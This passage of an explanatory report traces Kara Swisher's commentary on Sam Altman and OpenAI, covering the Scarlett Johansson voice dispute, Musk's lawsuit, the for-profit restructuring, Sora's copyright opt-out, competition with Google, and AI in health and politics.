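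Altman's post also mattered legally. In the 1980s Ford asked to use the singer Bette Midler's voice in advertisements and hired an impersonator when she refused, and Midler sued and won. Using another performer is not a complete defence if a company meant to imitate someone, and Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI's two approaches to Johansson and Altman's post both counted against the company. Swisher also brought up the Midler case. She said Johansson would need a "smoking gun" showing that OpenAI had wanted an imitation, and that the only thing resembling one had come from Altman, after the fact.

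Swisher's verdict holds up well. A week later, Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on a voice analysis that found a striking similarity between Sky and Johansson, but two women can sound alike without either copying the other. Before the Post's report appeared, Newton had written in Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* that after Johansson refused, OpenAI had gone ahead with a voice as close to hers as it could get. The casting dates make that claim hard to defend. But Newton also thought Altman's treatment of Johansson made the old board's complaint about his candor worth revisiting. Swisher didn't make that connection. Calling Altman boneheaded accuses him of poor judgement, which is a much milder charge than dishonesty.

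She was less sure why Altman had done it. She guessed that OpenAI had hired its actress, been disappointed with the result and gone after Johansson instead, or that Altman had been travelling and wasn't paying attention to what his staff were doing. Murati's account in June was closer to the second guess. Murati said that choosing the voice had not been a high priority, that she and Altman had not worked on it together, and that he had contacted Johansson after she had already picked Sky. "So he's freelancing it," Swisher said. Murati replied that he had his own connections and that "we weren't entirely coordinated on this one." Her account helps OpenAI against the accusation of copying, but it also means its chief executive was recruiting a film star for a product without fully coordinating with the person responsible for it.

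Swisher then told Murati that even if OpenAI had not stolen the voice, Altman "looked like Ursula," the sea witch who takes the heroine's voice in *The Little Mermaid*. She had also used the comparison on *Pivot*, where she credited it to someone else. She explained there that most people struggle to follow an argument about copyright and training data, but everyone understands a stolen voice. Murati admitted that she worried about the perception. The comparison is unfair to Altman as an account of the casting, and Swisher knew that, but she was using it to complain more broadly about technology companies that grab whatever they can. She ended the episode by warning listeners that "Ursula I mean Sam Altman" was stealing their voices.

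She was more serious about Voice Engine, an OpenAI tool that could recreate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. She asked why the company had made it at all, and repeated her rule for technologists that if their product could be an episode of *Black Mirror*, a TV series about technology gone wrong, maybe they shouldn't build it. Murati called that a hopeless approach. She said OpenAI had built the tool in 2022 and was still restricting access while the company worked with outside experts to make it safe.

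### "Feral and aggressive"

By late May Swisher thought the exit agreements, the departures and the Johansson dispute had all hurt Altman's "image of niceness and reasonableness," as she called it on *Pivot*. She added that to some extent he really was nicer and more reasonable than his peers. Earlier in that episode she had laughed at News Corp's promise to share its "journalistic expertise" with OpenAI in a licensing deal. She imagined Altman nodding thoughtfully in the meeting, and said that he "plays people like a fiddle."

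In June she told Murati, "I like Sam but I also think he's feral and aggressive." She said most people in technology were like that and it was not an issue for her. Her words were harsher than those she had used to his face in March, but she still didn't think these traits should disqualify him, and she had answered his critics in much the same way during the November 2023 crisis.

Her view of OpenAI shifted further between March, when she told Altman it was "just a company," and June, when she told Murati that the split over safety went back to how OpenAI began. Her explanation implied that the people who left had some reason to expect something different from an ordinary business, though she still thought they had been naive to expect it to last. In May she had predicted that OpenAI would be just fine because "startups, this is what happens."

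## How does she judge Altman's candor and OpenAI's direction now?

Since the summer of 2024, Swisher has said much more about OpenAI's direction than about Altman's honesty. She has criticised the company's motives and its use of other people's work, and questioned its prospects against Google.

### Altman himself

In late 2024 an interviewer asked Swisher what the public gets wrong about technology chief executives. She objected to the phrase "big tech," saying in Context's *‘AI is the internet’, says Kara Swisher* that some leaders were terrific, some were trying their best and some were terrible. She said it was useful to work out who would compromise and who "just wants to amass power," but she didn't say which kind Altman was.

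On 22 May 2025, Swisher devoted an episode of *On with Kara Swisher* to him, titled *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence*. Her guests had both just published books about him: Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, who wrote *The Optimist*, and Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*. According to the show's description, they discussed the November 2023 crisis and how Altman had used OpenAI's nonprofit status to recruit researchers and win over Musk. The second topic is partly about candor, because people who joined for a charitable mission would have a grievance if it had been used mainly to attract them. The description suggests what Swisher thought worth asking about, but it doesn't give her conclusions.

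Her harshest judgement seems to date from April 2026, just after the *New Yorker* published Farrow and Marantz's investigation. Marantz discussed it on a podcast on 11 April, and the summary in Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026) describes a leader who tells people what they want to hear, true or not. Swisher's interview with Eric Newcomer, *I'd rather have Ted Cruz make decisions about AI* (2026), followed three days later. It includes a four-minute chapter titled "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation," which comes after the chapter on whether she had been too close to Altman.

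The first half of that title is close to Altman's own defence, since he had told the *New Yorker* that he used to be too eager to avoid conflict, and the second half is close to the old board's complaint. The two are compatible, because a man who tells each person what they want to hear will sooner or later tell two people incompatible things, which is roughly what Toner said he had done with the directors. "Became" is the kindest word in the title because it allows that Altman once merely liked to please, and so that Swisher was right to like him.

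However, a chapter title is the show's summary rather than a quotation. This one could reflect her settled opinion or her interpretation of what Farrow and Marantz had just reported. It is good evidence that she discussed Altman as a manipulator, but weaker evidence that she thinks he lied to his board.

CNN posted Swisher's own interview with Altman a month later, on 17 May 2026, but it doesn't mention any of this, probably because they had recorded it long before. In CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), Altman says ChatGPT is "coming up on three years old," which dates the conversation to the autumn of 2025. The interview therefore doesn't show what she would have asked him after the *New Yorker* article.

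### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. Its profit-making arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI backed down and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The conversion went through that October on those terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the new corporation and the right to appoint its directors, and Microsoft got about 27 percent. OpenAI also dropped the cap on investors' returns, which Altman had been unable to specify to Swisher in March 2023.

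Swisher's clearest comments on OpenAI's shift toward profit came in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission by adding a for-profit arm. Altman and the other founders said Musk had known of their plans all along, as PBS News Hour reported.

Swisher and Galloway discussed Musk's testimony on 1 May, in Pivot's *Big Tech’s Day of Reckoning, Elon Takes the Stand* (2026). Galloway said he had heard that Altman tried and failed to raise $500 million for the nonprofit, and that Musk then insisted on a for-profit company of which he would own 80 percent. "That's exactly what happened," Swisher replied. She said Musk left because he thought OpenAI couldn't succeed, and that he signed away his rights when he did. She added that he had given $38 million, not the $100 million he had claimed elsewhere.

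Swisher first credited Musk with being the earliest person to warn her about AI, ten or fifteen years before. Over several interviews, the danger he described had softened from the Terminator to people living as house cats, and then to people as ants in the path of a highway. But she said he had since become "a greedy hypocrite" who had started his own AI company and was taking part in the damage he warned about.

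This is a strong case against Musk but a weaker defense of OpenAI. Musk was hypocritical to object, since he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control, but he could still be right that the charity's other founders shouldn't have built one. The jury didn't rule on that question. On 18 May it found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. According to Amanpour and Company, the jurors took only a couple of hours to reject the $150 billion claim.

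Swisher told Galloway she loved having these men under oath at the trial because "now I finally hear the things I thought were true." Her example was an old quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page had called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying too much about the human race. She talked only about Altman's performance. She expected him to be "smooth as silk" next to Musk, though she thought he had been looking rather sad online and said he had to hold himself together.

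By about the end of May she was less amused. In Calcalist's *The connection between Donald Trump and the tech elite*, she said "everyone involved in that story seemed petty and small." She worried that "this bunch of losers" ran companies that mattered so much to humanity's future, and thought they cared about money more than anything else. Altman was a defendant and one of the two main figures in the case, so "everyone" must include him. Eighteen months earlier she had warned against lumping technology leaders together.

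Still, she is criticizing greed and smallness here, not dishonesty. She uses the word "deceptive" in the same interview, but about the whole circle of technology executives around President Trump, and she doesn't name Altman.

### Other people's work

Swisher has criticised Altman by name over copyright. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI launched an app for its video generator, Sora, and told copyright holders that their material could appear in users' videos unless they opted out. Within days the company promised them more control and said it would try to share revenue with those who opted in. "Gosh, thanks a lot, Sam," Swisher said on 7 October, in Pivot's *OpenAI Backtracks, Elon's Netflix Boycott, and Instagram Safety Features* (2025). Altman had also said that OpenAI would somehow have to make money from the app to cover its costs, and Swisher responded that he shouldn't make it if he couldn't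 make money from it.

She assumed that OpenAI had changed course because it "heard holy hell from everybody," and she said its leaders still thought they could get away with anything. The order of events supports her. OpenAI began with an opt-out rule, which leaves owners to find out about the product and object, although it could have used an opt-in rule, which makes the company ask first. Galloway pointed out on the same episode that Adobe had made agreements with the creators whose work its image generator drew on.

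Galloway was angrier than Swisher. He asked whether his neighbours had to opt out of his breaking in and stealing their things, and he wanted creative people to hire lawyers and go after the AI companies early and often. Swisher compares the practice to shoplifting, as she did before OpenAI existed. In May 2026 she recalled making the comparison to Google's founders, who had asked her what difference it made if they took people's books. She said of technology companies, "Their mentality is to take it from you." She therefore treats Sora as the latest case of an industry habit. That broadens her criticism but also spares Altman some of it, even though he had been through the Johansson dispute only the year before and might have learned from it to ask first.

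### "A little Netscapey"

Swisher questions whether OpenAI will be the company that profits from AI, but she has never doubted that AI matters. "AI is the internet. Bigger, better, bigger, more," she told Context in 2024, and she advised other businesses to build on the cheap tools while the big companies were still subsidizing them.

Swisher expressed her doubts about OpenAI most sharply in December 2025, when Google's Gemini had been catching up with ChatGPT and Altman had declared a "code red." She told Bob Safian in Masters of Scale's *Kara Swisher takes on big tech* (2025) that she kept asking herself whether OpenAI was Google or Netscape, the company whose browser popularized the web in the 1990s before Microsoft crushed it. "It's feeling a little Netscapey these days," she said. She thought OpenAI was a long way ahead, but said that in technology "the plains are covered with the bodies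 of pioneers."

She argued that Google already had the technology, people, data and businesses it needed, so it was surprising that it had ever fallen behind. Google also has a distribution advantage that she didn't mention. Microsoft beat Netscape largely by shipping its own browser with Windows, and Google can likewise put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone. She was just as doubtful about the device OpenAI was developing with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. "I don't care. I think these devices are stupid," she said. She thought that if people were going to wear AI, they would probably do it through something like the AirPods they already owned, which favoured Apple and Google.

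Investors disagreed with Swisher, and by April 2026 OpenAI had raised more money than any company ever, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Their investment is weak evidence against her view, because Netscape also raised money easily.

She can sound inconsistent on whether AI is a bubble. She told Safian it was "not a bubble necessarily because people are buying it," while a chapter of an interview from about the same time, Bloomberg's *Kara Swisher Is Thinking About Life After Trump*, is titled "You would be 'stupid' to ignore the AI bubble." The two are compatible if she means that the technology is real but spending has run ahead of it, which is how she explained it to Safian. She compared AI to Amazon, which went on for years before it had a good business, and to the gold rush, in which people wasted fortunes but California was built. She expected one or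 two big winners and said nobody knew yet who they were.

Swisher did call Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies buy, a bubble, because she thought Apple, Google and everyone else would end up making their own chips. When Safian objected that Nvidia had paying customers, she answered that Cisco, the network equipment maker whose shares collapsed after the dot-com boom, had them too.

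By May 2026 some evidence supported her caution about OpenAI. On Pivot she discussed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, that it was losing subscribers, and that people inside were worried about its spending plans. OpenAI denied a rift between Altman and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, over computing resources. Swisher said the company was "seeing a lot of bumps" on its way to going public, and asked Galloway whether a reckoning was coming. He was blunter than she was about the missed targets, but she was no longer saying, as she had in May 2024, that OpenAI would be just fine.

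### Health and children

The CNN interview was part of *Kara Swisher Wants to Live Forever*, her series about the business of living longer. Altman was there partly because he had invested a large sum in Retro Biosciences, which tries to return cells to a younger state and hopes to give people ten more healthy years. He also stood by his prediction that AI would be able to treat or at least mitigate most diseases by 2035. Swisher told him that experts worried less about discovery than about how long it takes to get a treatment into the clinic, and that the delay was getting worse.

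She then asked how many people at OpenAI worked on health. Altman said he didn't know the size of the team, only that it was "not tiny" and growing fast. She recalled early internet companies saying they were there to help humanity, and thinking, "No, you're not." She also brought up an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which aliens who claim they have come to serve mankind turn out to be planning to eat it. She asked how he would answer people who thought the health goals were just marketing for everything else.

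Altman said that health was probably among the top three uses of ChatGPT, and conceded that it was only one of OpenAI's goals. His answer reasonably described what customers do, but Swisher had asked about the company's motives. She evidently remained unpersuaded, because in May 2026 she told Calcalist that OpenAI did not necessarily work on medicine out of a wish to help people. She wasn't denying that its products can help, since she had told Altman how ChatGPT, given a photograph of her hand, correctly asked whether she had walked through a thorn bush.

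She was easier on him about children. She mentioned "a kid who was using ChatGPT to tragic effects" and asked what worried him. Altman said he was increasingly worried about mental health because people had very quickly begun to treat ChatGPT as a life coach or therapist. He said OpenAI was working "super hard" to understand the change. In the version CNN released, her next question was about the 250 doctors OpenAI had engaged and whether medicine needed a human element. In March 2023 she had asked him who would be liable for a chatbot's advice to a teenager, and it would have been natural to ask again in late 2025, when the question was no longer hypothetical.

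She also objects more broadly to how agreeable chatbots are. She told Safian that technology companies worship products without friction, and that people, especially young ones, will "atrophy" in relationships where they never have to try. Galloway said on Pivot that her interview with the parents of a boy who had died by suicide made him uneasy about a chatbot Google had built to give advice in Galloway's voice, and he had Google take it down. But she hasn't aimed these complaints about chatbots at OpenAI more than at its rivals.

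### Washington

In the CNN interview, Altman told Swisher, as he had in 2023, that OpenAI would have been a government project in a well-functioning society. Swisher again put most of the blame on Washington, saying that technology people move into empty spaces and that the government had "abrogated its responsibility." But she also told him that decisions about human survival were now "in the hands of very few people and it's all private," putting it more sharply than she had three years earlier.

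The government has changed, and Swisher calls Trump "coin-operated," meaning that executives put money in and he does what they want. On Masters of Scale she named Altman among the executives who now appear everywhere because they are close to the president, along with Apple's Tim Cook, who had brought Trump a gold statue. It was a passing mention, and she was more scornful of others. She has spoken much more strongly about the group, telling Calcalist that the link between Trump and the technology elite was "an existential threat to humanity" and that its members wanted defence contracts and no regulation. Not every word of that is a verdict on Altman, but OpenAI is plainly one of the companies she has in mind when she talks about private control of AI.

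Since 2023 Swisher has wanted a more active government to address OpenAI's problems, but she says the current one is for sale. She still seems to think an elected politician is better than none. She told Newcomer that she would rather have Ted Cruz, the conservative Republican senator from Texas, making decisions about AI than the industry itself. She wants permanent bodies in which executives, academics and regulators have to argue with one another, "even if it slows progress," but she doesn't want the state to nationalise the companies. She complained that Trump's new council of science advisers had no critic or regulator, only businesspeople with ties to AI companies.
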